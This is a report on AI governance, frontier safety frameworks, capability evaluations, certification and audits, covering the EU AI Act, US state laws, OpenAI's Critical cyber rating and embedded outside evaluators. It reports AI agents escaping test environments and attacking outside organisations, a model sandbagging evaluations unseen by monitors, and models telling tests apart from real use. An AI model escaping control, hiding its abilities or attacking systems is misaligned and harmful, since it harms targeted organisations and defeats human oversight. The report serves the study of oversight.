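In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the medical device rules and moving them to Section B as well. Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal, and the Omnibus they adopted seven months after it keeps medical devices in Section A. For now, manufacturers should plan for both laws. Little of their work on data and testing would be wasted if the proposal succeeded, because the AI requirements would probably move into medical device law, as they did for machinery.

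If the ranking software turns out to be a medical device, the example firm will need a clinical evaluation in addition to the work it has planned for the AI Act.

### What engineers make of the standards

Engineers who work with these documents complain mostly about what they leave out. Flehmig and colleagues call TR 5469 an initial guide that leaves gaps without recommendations. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concerns from a panel on robots and vehicles at the 2026 SAE World Congress. The five panellists, who included engineers from General Motors and the car supplier Aptiv, considered ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 useful foundations. But they said that firms remain unsure what evidence is acceptable, who is liable and what they must do after deployment.

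The panel recommended keeping the old methods of hazard analysis, traceable requirements and layers of protection, and extending them to cover dependence on data and performance that drifts over time. A good test result may not carry over to the product. In one of the panel's examples, a model trained on high-resolution simulated images will fail if the real camera has a lower resolution.

The panel also objected to rigid rules. A self-driving car may need to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard, so the panel wants regulators to require a transparent order of priorities instead of strict obedience to traffic law. This is reasonable for an obvious emergency, but it would again leave the manufacturer to decide how much danger justifies breaking a rule.

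Li and colleagues summarise a discussion among a few specialists, several of whom build such systems or advise on their safety, and they record little disagreement. Their account is better evidence of the problems that concern practitioners than of how many firms have them. The panel's most practical advice is to define early where a system will operate, because a system with defined limits is easier to validate. The emergency brake example supports this, since its safety case was already large even though it covered only country roads in a simulator.

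## Safety frameworks for developers of the most capable models

The example firm can test how its software ranks emergency calls, but it can't find out whether the language model it uses could also help somebody attack a power grid, so the model's developer has to check that. The AI Act and laws in three US states require the largest developers to look for such abilities and to document what they do when a model has them.

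### Which developers the laws cover

Lawmakers mostly measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less capable than its operation count suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

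California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the law's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying three figures: 6, the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

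6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold but only about a third of California's. The developer would have systemic-risk duties in the EU but, whatever its revenue, none under SB 53 unless it had also trained another model above that law's threshold. The same is true of the example firm's supplier, whose model used an invented 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Both laws also count later training of the same model, so if the developer used another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model to reason or use tools, it would reach the Californian threshold as well.

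The number of operations used in training only roughly indicates a model's ability, since a developer with better methods can get the same ability from less computing. Under the revenue test, a start-up with billions from investors but no sales could train a model of any size and have only the lighter Californian duties.

### The Code of Practice, commitment by commitment

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments.

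1. Framework: The developer writes a safety framework, applies it and reviews it at least once a year. It gives a copy to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and records how and why it changes the text.
2. Identifying risks: The developer always examines four risks, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others.
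3. Analysing risks: It tests the model, works out how harm could come about and estimates how likely and severe it would be.
4. Accepting risks: It sets criteria for acceptable risk, usually as levels of ability with a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the model meets them.
5. Safety measures: It may, for instance, filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests or release it in stages.
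6. Security measures: It protects the model's parameters at least against insiders and against outside attackers who have no state behind them.
7. Model reports: Before release, it explains to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, and it keeps this report up to date.
8. Responsibilities: It assigns people and money to each task and lets staff raise concerns without reprisals.
9. Serious incidents: It tracks incidents and reports them within periods that depend on the harm.
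10. Records: It keeps documentation and publishes summaries of its framework and model reports where this helps to reduce systemic risk.

The fourth commitment lets the developer set its own limit, as the draft standard prEN 18228 does for high-risk systems. But the Code provides a stronger check, because the AI Office sees the developer's reasoning before release and can also evaluate the model.

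According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list was longer at the start, when 26 companies signed and Meta announced that it would not, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

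The number of signatures is a poor guide to how many dangerous models the chapter covers. Many of the 21 signatories are small companies whose models probably fall below the threshold, and neither Meta nor any Chinese developer has signed. The European Commission points out that companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must demonstrate compliance by other means. The AI Office can also question them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, and put extra questions about Article 55 to providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, written from the perspective of a law firm that represents providers).

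### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a frontier model materially contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The example firm's main hazard, that bad rankings seriously harm five callers a year, is far outside this definition, so the firm will learn nothing about it from the supplier's framework.

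The New York and Illinois laws follow the Californian pattern, with additions of their own.

| Law | In force from | Duties of large frontier developers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents; summarise risks from internal use for the state's emergency office; protect whistleblowers | Attorney general |
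| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state; publish a framework; report critical incidents | A state office for frontier developers; attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Independent auditors as well, from 2028 |

New York also sets its revenue threshold at $500 million, and it fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's maximum is $1 million per violation. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing, so the laws probably influence developers more through publicity and the risk of lawsuits than through fines. New York gives developers less time than California to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois audits the first that any state has required.

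The American laws depend heavily on what a company promises. Under California's SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework or if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 sets no minimum for how safe a model has to be. A developer with a demanding framework therefore has more ways to break the law than one with a vague framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The EU's rules reduce this problem because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risk regardless of what they promise in their frameworks.

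### From a dangerous ability to a decision

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks use different terms but mostly follow the same sequence.

The developer chooses an ability that could do great harm, such as hacking. It sets a threshold, which describes how capable a model must be before the existing safeguards no longer suffice. It then tests the model, usually with refusals switched off and with good tools, to find out the most it can do. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must add the safeguards its framework prescribes. Finally, someone with authority decides whether the company may continue training the model, use it internally or release it.

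The example firm has every reason to help its software score well, whereas a high score in these tests creates problems for a frontier developer. If its model does well at hacking, the developer has to pay for safeguards and may lose weeks to a competitor, so it gains from testing half-heartedly. The model may also hide what it can do. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

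A framework triggered by test scores needs some assurance that those scores reflect what the model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides its reasoning in coded text.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

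On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, reaches this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the immediate steps: isolated test environments, encryption of the model's parameters, monitoring of all the model's actions as an agent, and a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

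In further tests, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it took control of a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model was Critical, the first to reach this level. The company released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first notice.

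The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new tests that a version must pass before staff may use it, and monitors that alert people who can stop the work. OpenAI had already paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after one of its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Together, the framework and the incident slowed the company down, but only by weeks.

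The evidence for the rating is easier to follow than the evidence for the decision to release the model. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but published no figure for the remaining risk. In one set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also face filters outside the model, closer monitoring of suspicious accounts and limits on who may use the most advanced functions. An outsider would most like to know how much protection these layers add.

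OpenAI also tested whether models would behave badly even without a malicious user. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra did so in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

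### What the British tests add

Outside testers broadly confirmed the rating. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra on whole attacks.

The AI Security Institute used a cyber range, or simulated company network, called Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a network with a reviewed security design and no planted way to break in. Finding a planted weakness would show only that a model can find what testers have hidden. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model first completed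 the institute's range for a small, weakly defended company only in April. The institute thinks the Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's rating of both models.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. If the attempts were independent, its success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The results don't establish a rate for other networks, and the conditions favoured the attacker. The model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) emphasises. But the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars in computing, so an attacker who got past the safeguards could afford to fail often. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's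 National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The institute published these results on 1 December, three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. They are good evidence that OpenAI was right to apply its highest level, but they provide little evidence about whether the release was safe, because the institute switched off the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it decided to release the model.

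### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit that promotes quantitative risk management, grades companies' published frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to 12 companies. The 65 criteria are drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and are grouped under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

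The 12 frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice for every criterion would score 52 per cent, so most firms could improve substantially by adopting practices already in use. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a level of ability at which the company would stop development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

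SaferAI's percentages are based on what a company has written, so a careful developer that publishes little can score lower than a careless one with a good drafter. The criteria also favour SaferAI's own view that developers should quantify risk. The list of missing items is still useful, because anyone can check whether a framework contains them.

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a broader comparison, the *AI Safety Index*, in December 2025. Independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including the harm their current products do and how openly they share information. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D minus. Both comparisons put the same two companies first and found that no company does well. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both rely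 largely on what companies disclose.

### Vague thresholds and promises that companies can change

A threshold can leave a company a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI's definition of Critical, for example, refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number. If a model can break into three systems out of ten, one company might call that many and another might not. OpenAI took the cautious view when this was in doubt for Astra, but it was free to do the opposite.

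Companies reply that exact limits would give false precision. Nobody has data on how often a model with a given ability leads to a catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, makes a related point in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, calling risk management frameworks "still immature". The argument is more convincing for probabilities than for abilities, which developers can measure. A framework could specify how many hardened systems the tests will include and how many successes trigger the next level.

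Critics also object that companies can rewrite the rules. Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if it rated the risk Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and develop it further only if the rating was High or lower. The April 2025 version replaced these ratings with a judgment on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Since OpenAI no longer publishes ratings with safeguards in place, outsiders can't tell whether Astra would have passed the old test. The new version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic similarly gave up its pledge to stop training models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in advance.

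The better reason for such changes is that tests go out of date, as ExploitBench did when Astra scored 100 per cent, so a framework that nobody could revise would soon measure nothing. This justifies replacing a test, but not weakening what a company must do after a bad result. Companies defend the weaker requirements by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. This may be true, and a promise that lapses when a rival breaks it can still be worth something. But the public can't rely on it as a limit, because it lasts only as long as the least careful company keeps to it.

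The laws make revisions more visible but don't prevent them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, and signatories of the EU Code must explain changes to the AI Office. A simple improvement would be to forbid a developer from changing a model's thresholds once it has started testing the model. For the same reason, the example firm has to choose its sample size before it sees any results.

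### The Commission's planned investigations

The first big test of the EU's rules concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. After finding the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient, the AI Office sent both companies formal questions in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

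People quoted by Bloomberg on 4 December said formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover. So far nobody has found that either company broke the Act.

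The EU AI Act may not apply to a model that escapes during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry considers the exemption clear, and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service. A Commission official answered that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) sets out both positions, which first appeared in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

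The comparison with a virus is a good argument for having such a rule but a weaker argument that Article 2(8) contains it. The exemption depends on whether the provider has released the model, and doesn't mention where the effects occur. It doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, and neither company planned to attack anyone. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, reads the exemption as ending once a model is deployed, even if only inside the company. On that reading, the Act could apply to a model that staff already used for their daily work, even if no customer had access to it.

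The Commission has better support in Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But this duty applies to models on the market, so the exemption looks weak if the agents ran on a model that the company had already released, while the companies have the stronger case if the model was unreleased. Sources quoted by Bloomberg say the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, whose commitments on risk assessment begin during development. Breaking the Code isn't an offence in itself, but a signatory that departs from it can no longer use it to show compliance.

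Timing may also complicate enforcement, because OpenAI disclosed its breach in July and the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. The Commission also has few staff for such a case. The unit responsible had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. An open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, which it must now largely take on trust.

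California's SB 53 leaves less room for this dispute. It requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from models used only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

### Why developers can't agree on a yardstick

Each company tests its models against its own thresholds, so a "Critical" model at OpenAI has no exact equivalent elsewhere. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

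Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model gives a probability to the one that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 2.8. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is a useful measure because it falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more data, whereas a model can go from failing a hacking test to solving it within a few months.

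Companies would have to agree even on how to calculate perplexity, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. If one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, the first has a perplexity of 2² = 4 and the second 2^1.6, or about 3, although the second predicts the passage no better. Developers can correct for this by calculating per character. They would also need a text that no model has trained on, and somebody to keep it secret.

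The measure is harder to relate to human ability. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small models of the time. Those models were not superhuman in any sense that matters for safety, so a limit would have to be based on comparing models with each other.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives Anthropic's own figures and offers to collaborate on the idea. But Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, can teach it to plan, write programs and use tools. Such a model can do far more than one that only predicts text, even if its perplexity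 is no lower, so a limit based on perplexity would push developers to put more of their computing into reinforcement learning. This objection is serious because reinforcement learning also makes models better at hacking.

The two companies could add a second measure for what reinforcement learning contributes. It would probably have to be a set of tasks, which they would need to agree on and replace whenever a model solved them all.

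## Self-assessment, certification and outside audit

Once a firm has tested and secured its system, it has to show others that the system meets the requirements. It can declare this itself, pay an outside body for a certificate, or let an auditor examine the system and report the findings. With a declaration, the firm takes legal responsibility for a claim that nobody else has checked. A certificate adds an outsider's judgment that the firm meets the requirements, but usually doesn't show whether it met them easily or barely. An audit report can include the findings, even bad ones, and doesn't have to conclude that the system passed.

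Anyone who relies on a certificate also has to trust the certifier, so national accreditation bodies, such as DAkkS in Germany and ANAB in the United States, check certifiers. They examine whether a certifier is competent and impartial, watch some of its auditors at work, and can withdraw its accreditation. Companies without accreditation may also sell certificates, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's.

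### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the procedure depends on what the system is for. Providers of most Annex III systems use internal control, set out in Annex VI, and no outside body takes part. The example firm follows this procedure, because within Annex III only the biometric uses can require an outside body. It has to take six steps before the first sale under the new rules:

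1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical file to judge whether the software meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the software, and its plan for monitoring it after release, match the file.
4. It signs the EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system and the standards applied, and keeps it for ten years.
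5. It adds the CE mark, in digital form if it sells the software only digitally.
6. It registers itself and the system in the EU database.

Nobody outside the firm has to read the file before the sale, though an authority can demand it later. The firm could pay a certifier to check it against EN 18286, but a voluntary certificate would not change the procedure or who is responsible.

The biometric uses in Annex III include identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive characteristics and recognising their emotions. Providers of these systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Neither exists yet for the requirements on the system itself, so every such provider would currently need a notified body. Once the Commission cites the missing standards, the burden of proof will shift, and a company that sells software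 for reading customers' emotions will be able to assess itself without an outside check if it fully applies them.

A provider that needs a notified body follows the procedure in Annex VII. The provider chooses a body and applies to it, and the body assesses the quality management system and the technical file. The body can inspect the training and test data, require further tests or run its own. It may examine the trained model only when other ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient. If satisfied, it issues a certificate for at most four years and audits the provider periodically. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The provider still signs the declaration of conformity and remains responsible.

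The CE mark is the same after either procedure, but if a notified body took part, its four-digit number appears beside the mark. The ranking software will have no number unless it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. For a dispatch centre, the mark alone is therefore not evidence that an outsider has examined the software.

The Commission lists notified bodies in its NANDO database, separately for each law. A body that has approved lifts for decades cannot assess biometric software until a member state also notifies it for the AI Act. The number of bodies notified under older product laws is therefore a poor guide to the capacity for AI assessments. The Omnibus temporarily lets medical device bodies work under the AI Act, which suggests that lawmakers expected a shortage. A provider that needs a notified body should check the current list and get an assessment date from a body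 on it before promising customers a launch date.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

If a tender requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the example firm will have to hire a certifier, which audits in two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the scope, the policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability, and checks that the firm has audited itself. Stage 1 shows whether the firm is ready for stage 2, in which the auditor checks whether staff do what the documents describe.

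Suppose the firm's procedure requires a second person to review every correction from a dispatch centre before the firm uses it to adapt the model. The auditor picks five corrections from March and asks who reviewed them. If one has no reviewer, this is probably a minor nonconformity, and a credible plan to fix it is enough for a certificate. If the reviews stopped in January, the nonconformity is major, and the certifier has to verify that the firm has fixed the problem before issuing a certificate.

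The certificate is valid for three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once a year, looks at part of the system each time, and carries out a full audit before renewing the certificate. Auditors work from samples throughout, so a certificate doesn't mean that every record is in order.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It covers what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already bars a certifier from certifying a management system on which it has consulted in the previous two years. ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, after Amazon Web Services and Anthropic got their first certificates. A customer can reasonably ask whether the certifier has since been accredited under the new standard.

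The Amazon certificate of November 2024 covered only Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A firm that used Transcribe to turn calls into text could rely on the certificate, but one that trained its own speech model on Amazon's SageMaker could not.

Besides the services named on a certificate, a buyer should check the legal entity, the sites, the expiry date and whether the scope covers developing AI, supplying it or only using it. Buyers can confirm an individual accredited certificate in the online database IAF CertSearch. Worldwide totals are harder to rely on because ISO issues no certificates itself, and the totals that consultants quote may mix accredited and unaccredited certificates or count a company with several sites more than once.

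### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators into their offices to investigate questions that a management certificate would not answer, such as whether a frontier model might work against its developer. The terms of this access differ greatly.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, "employee-like access". The team has six members. They have company computers and desks, and can see about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged information and, normally, the architecture of the models. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news article, sets out three levels at which Anthropic admits evaluators:

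| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic selects for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | Broader | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and the evaluator may comment on whether they were justified |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | As at level 2 |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides what falls within the redaction categories (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR may always state what access it had.

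In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much redaction can matter. It examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is broader than the set categories it described in October. Readers learned what METR concluded and which kinds of evidence were missing, but they could not check the reasoning.

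METR has still published disagreements with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In October it had reviewed another part of the same report, on models that act against their developer's intentions. It also accepted that this risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic could have blocked that review under the older terms but didn't.

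OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators employee-like access in September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a narrower arrangement in which four assessors work on agreed subjects, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work.
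- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans to test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, is analysing training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because the laws and frameworks for frontier developers increasingly focus on dangers before release. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board still receives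 the complete findings and can hear disputes. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a different restriction on Apollo Research, which cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If an employee mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could use this as a lead but could not publish it without OpenAI's confirmation or its own independent evidence.

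Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. NPR reports both positions in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By 4 December, Apollo had also reported limits on its access, and Nightingale's researchers thought these limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

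Von Arx's objection is strongest when an assessor wants to show that something did not happen. One transcript can prove that a model tried to disable a monitor, but to conclude that no model ever tried, an assessor needs to know which records exist and which are missing. Colleagues' messages are a good way to find out.

Either company can end its arrangement when the contract allows, but from 2028 Illinois will require the large frontier developers its law covers to get an independent audit every year. New York City has required yearly audits of a much simpler kind of AI since 2023, and researchers have studied the outcomes.

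### What compulsory audits produced in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using software to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The audit's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

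Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). By November 2024, after searching for more than a year, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found reports for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

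These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human conclusion, and employers judge this for themselves. Two companies could use identical software, and only the one that gives the score more weight would need an audit. An employer with no report on its website may use no such tool, may consider itself exempt or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

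The office of New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one case of possible non-compliance, while the state auditors found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The difference suggests that weak checking explains much of the low count, though 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate.

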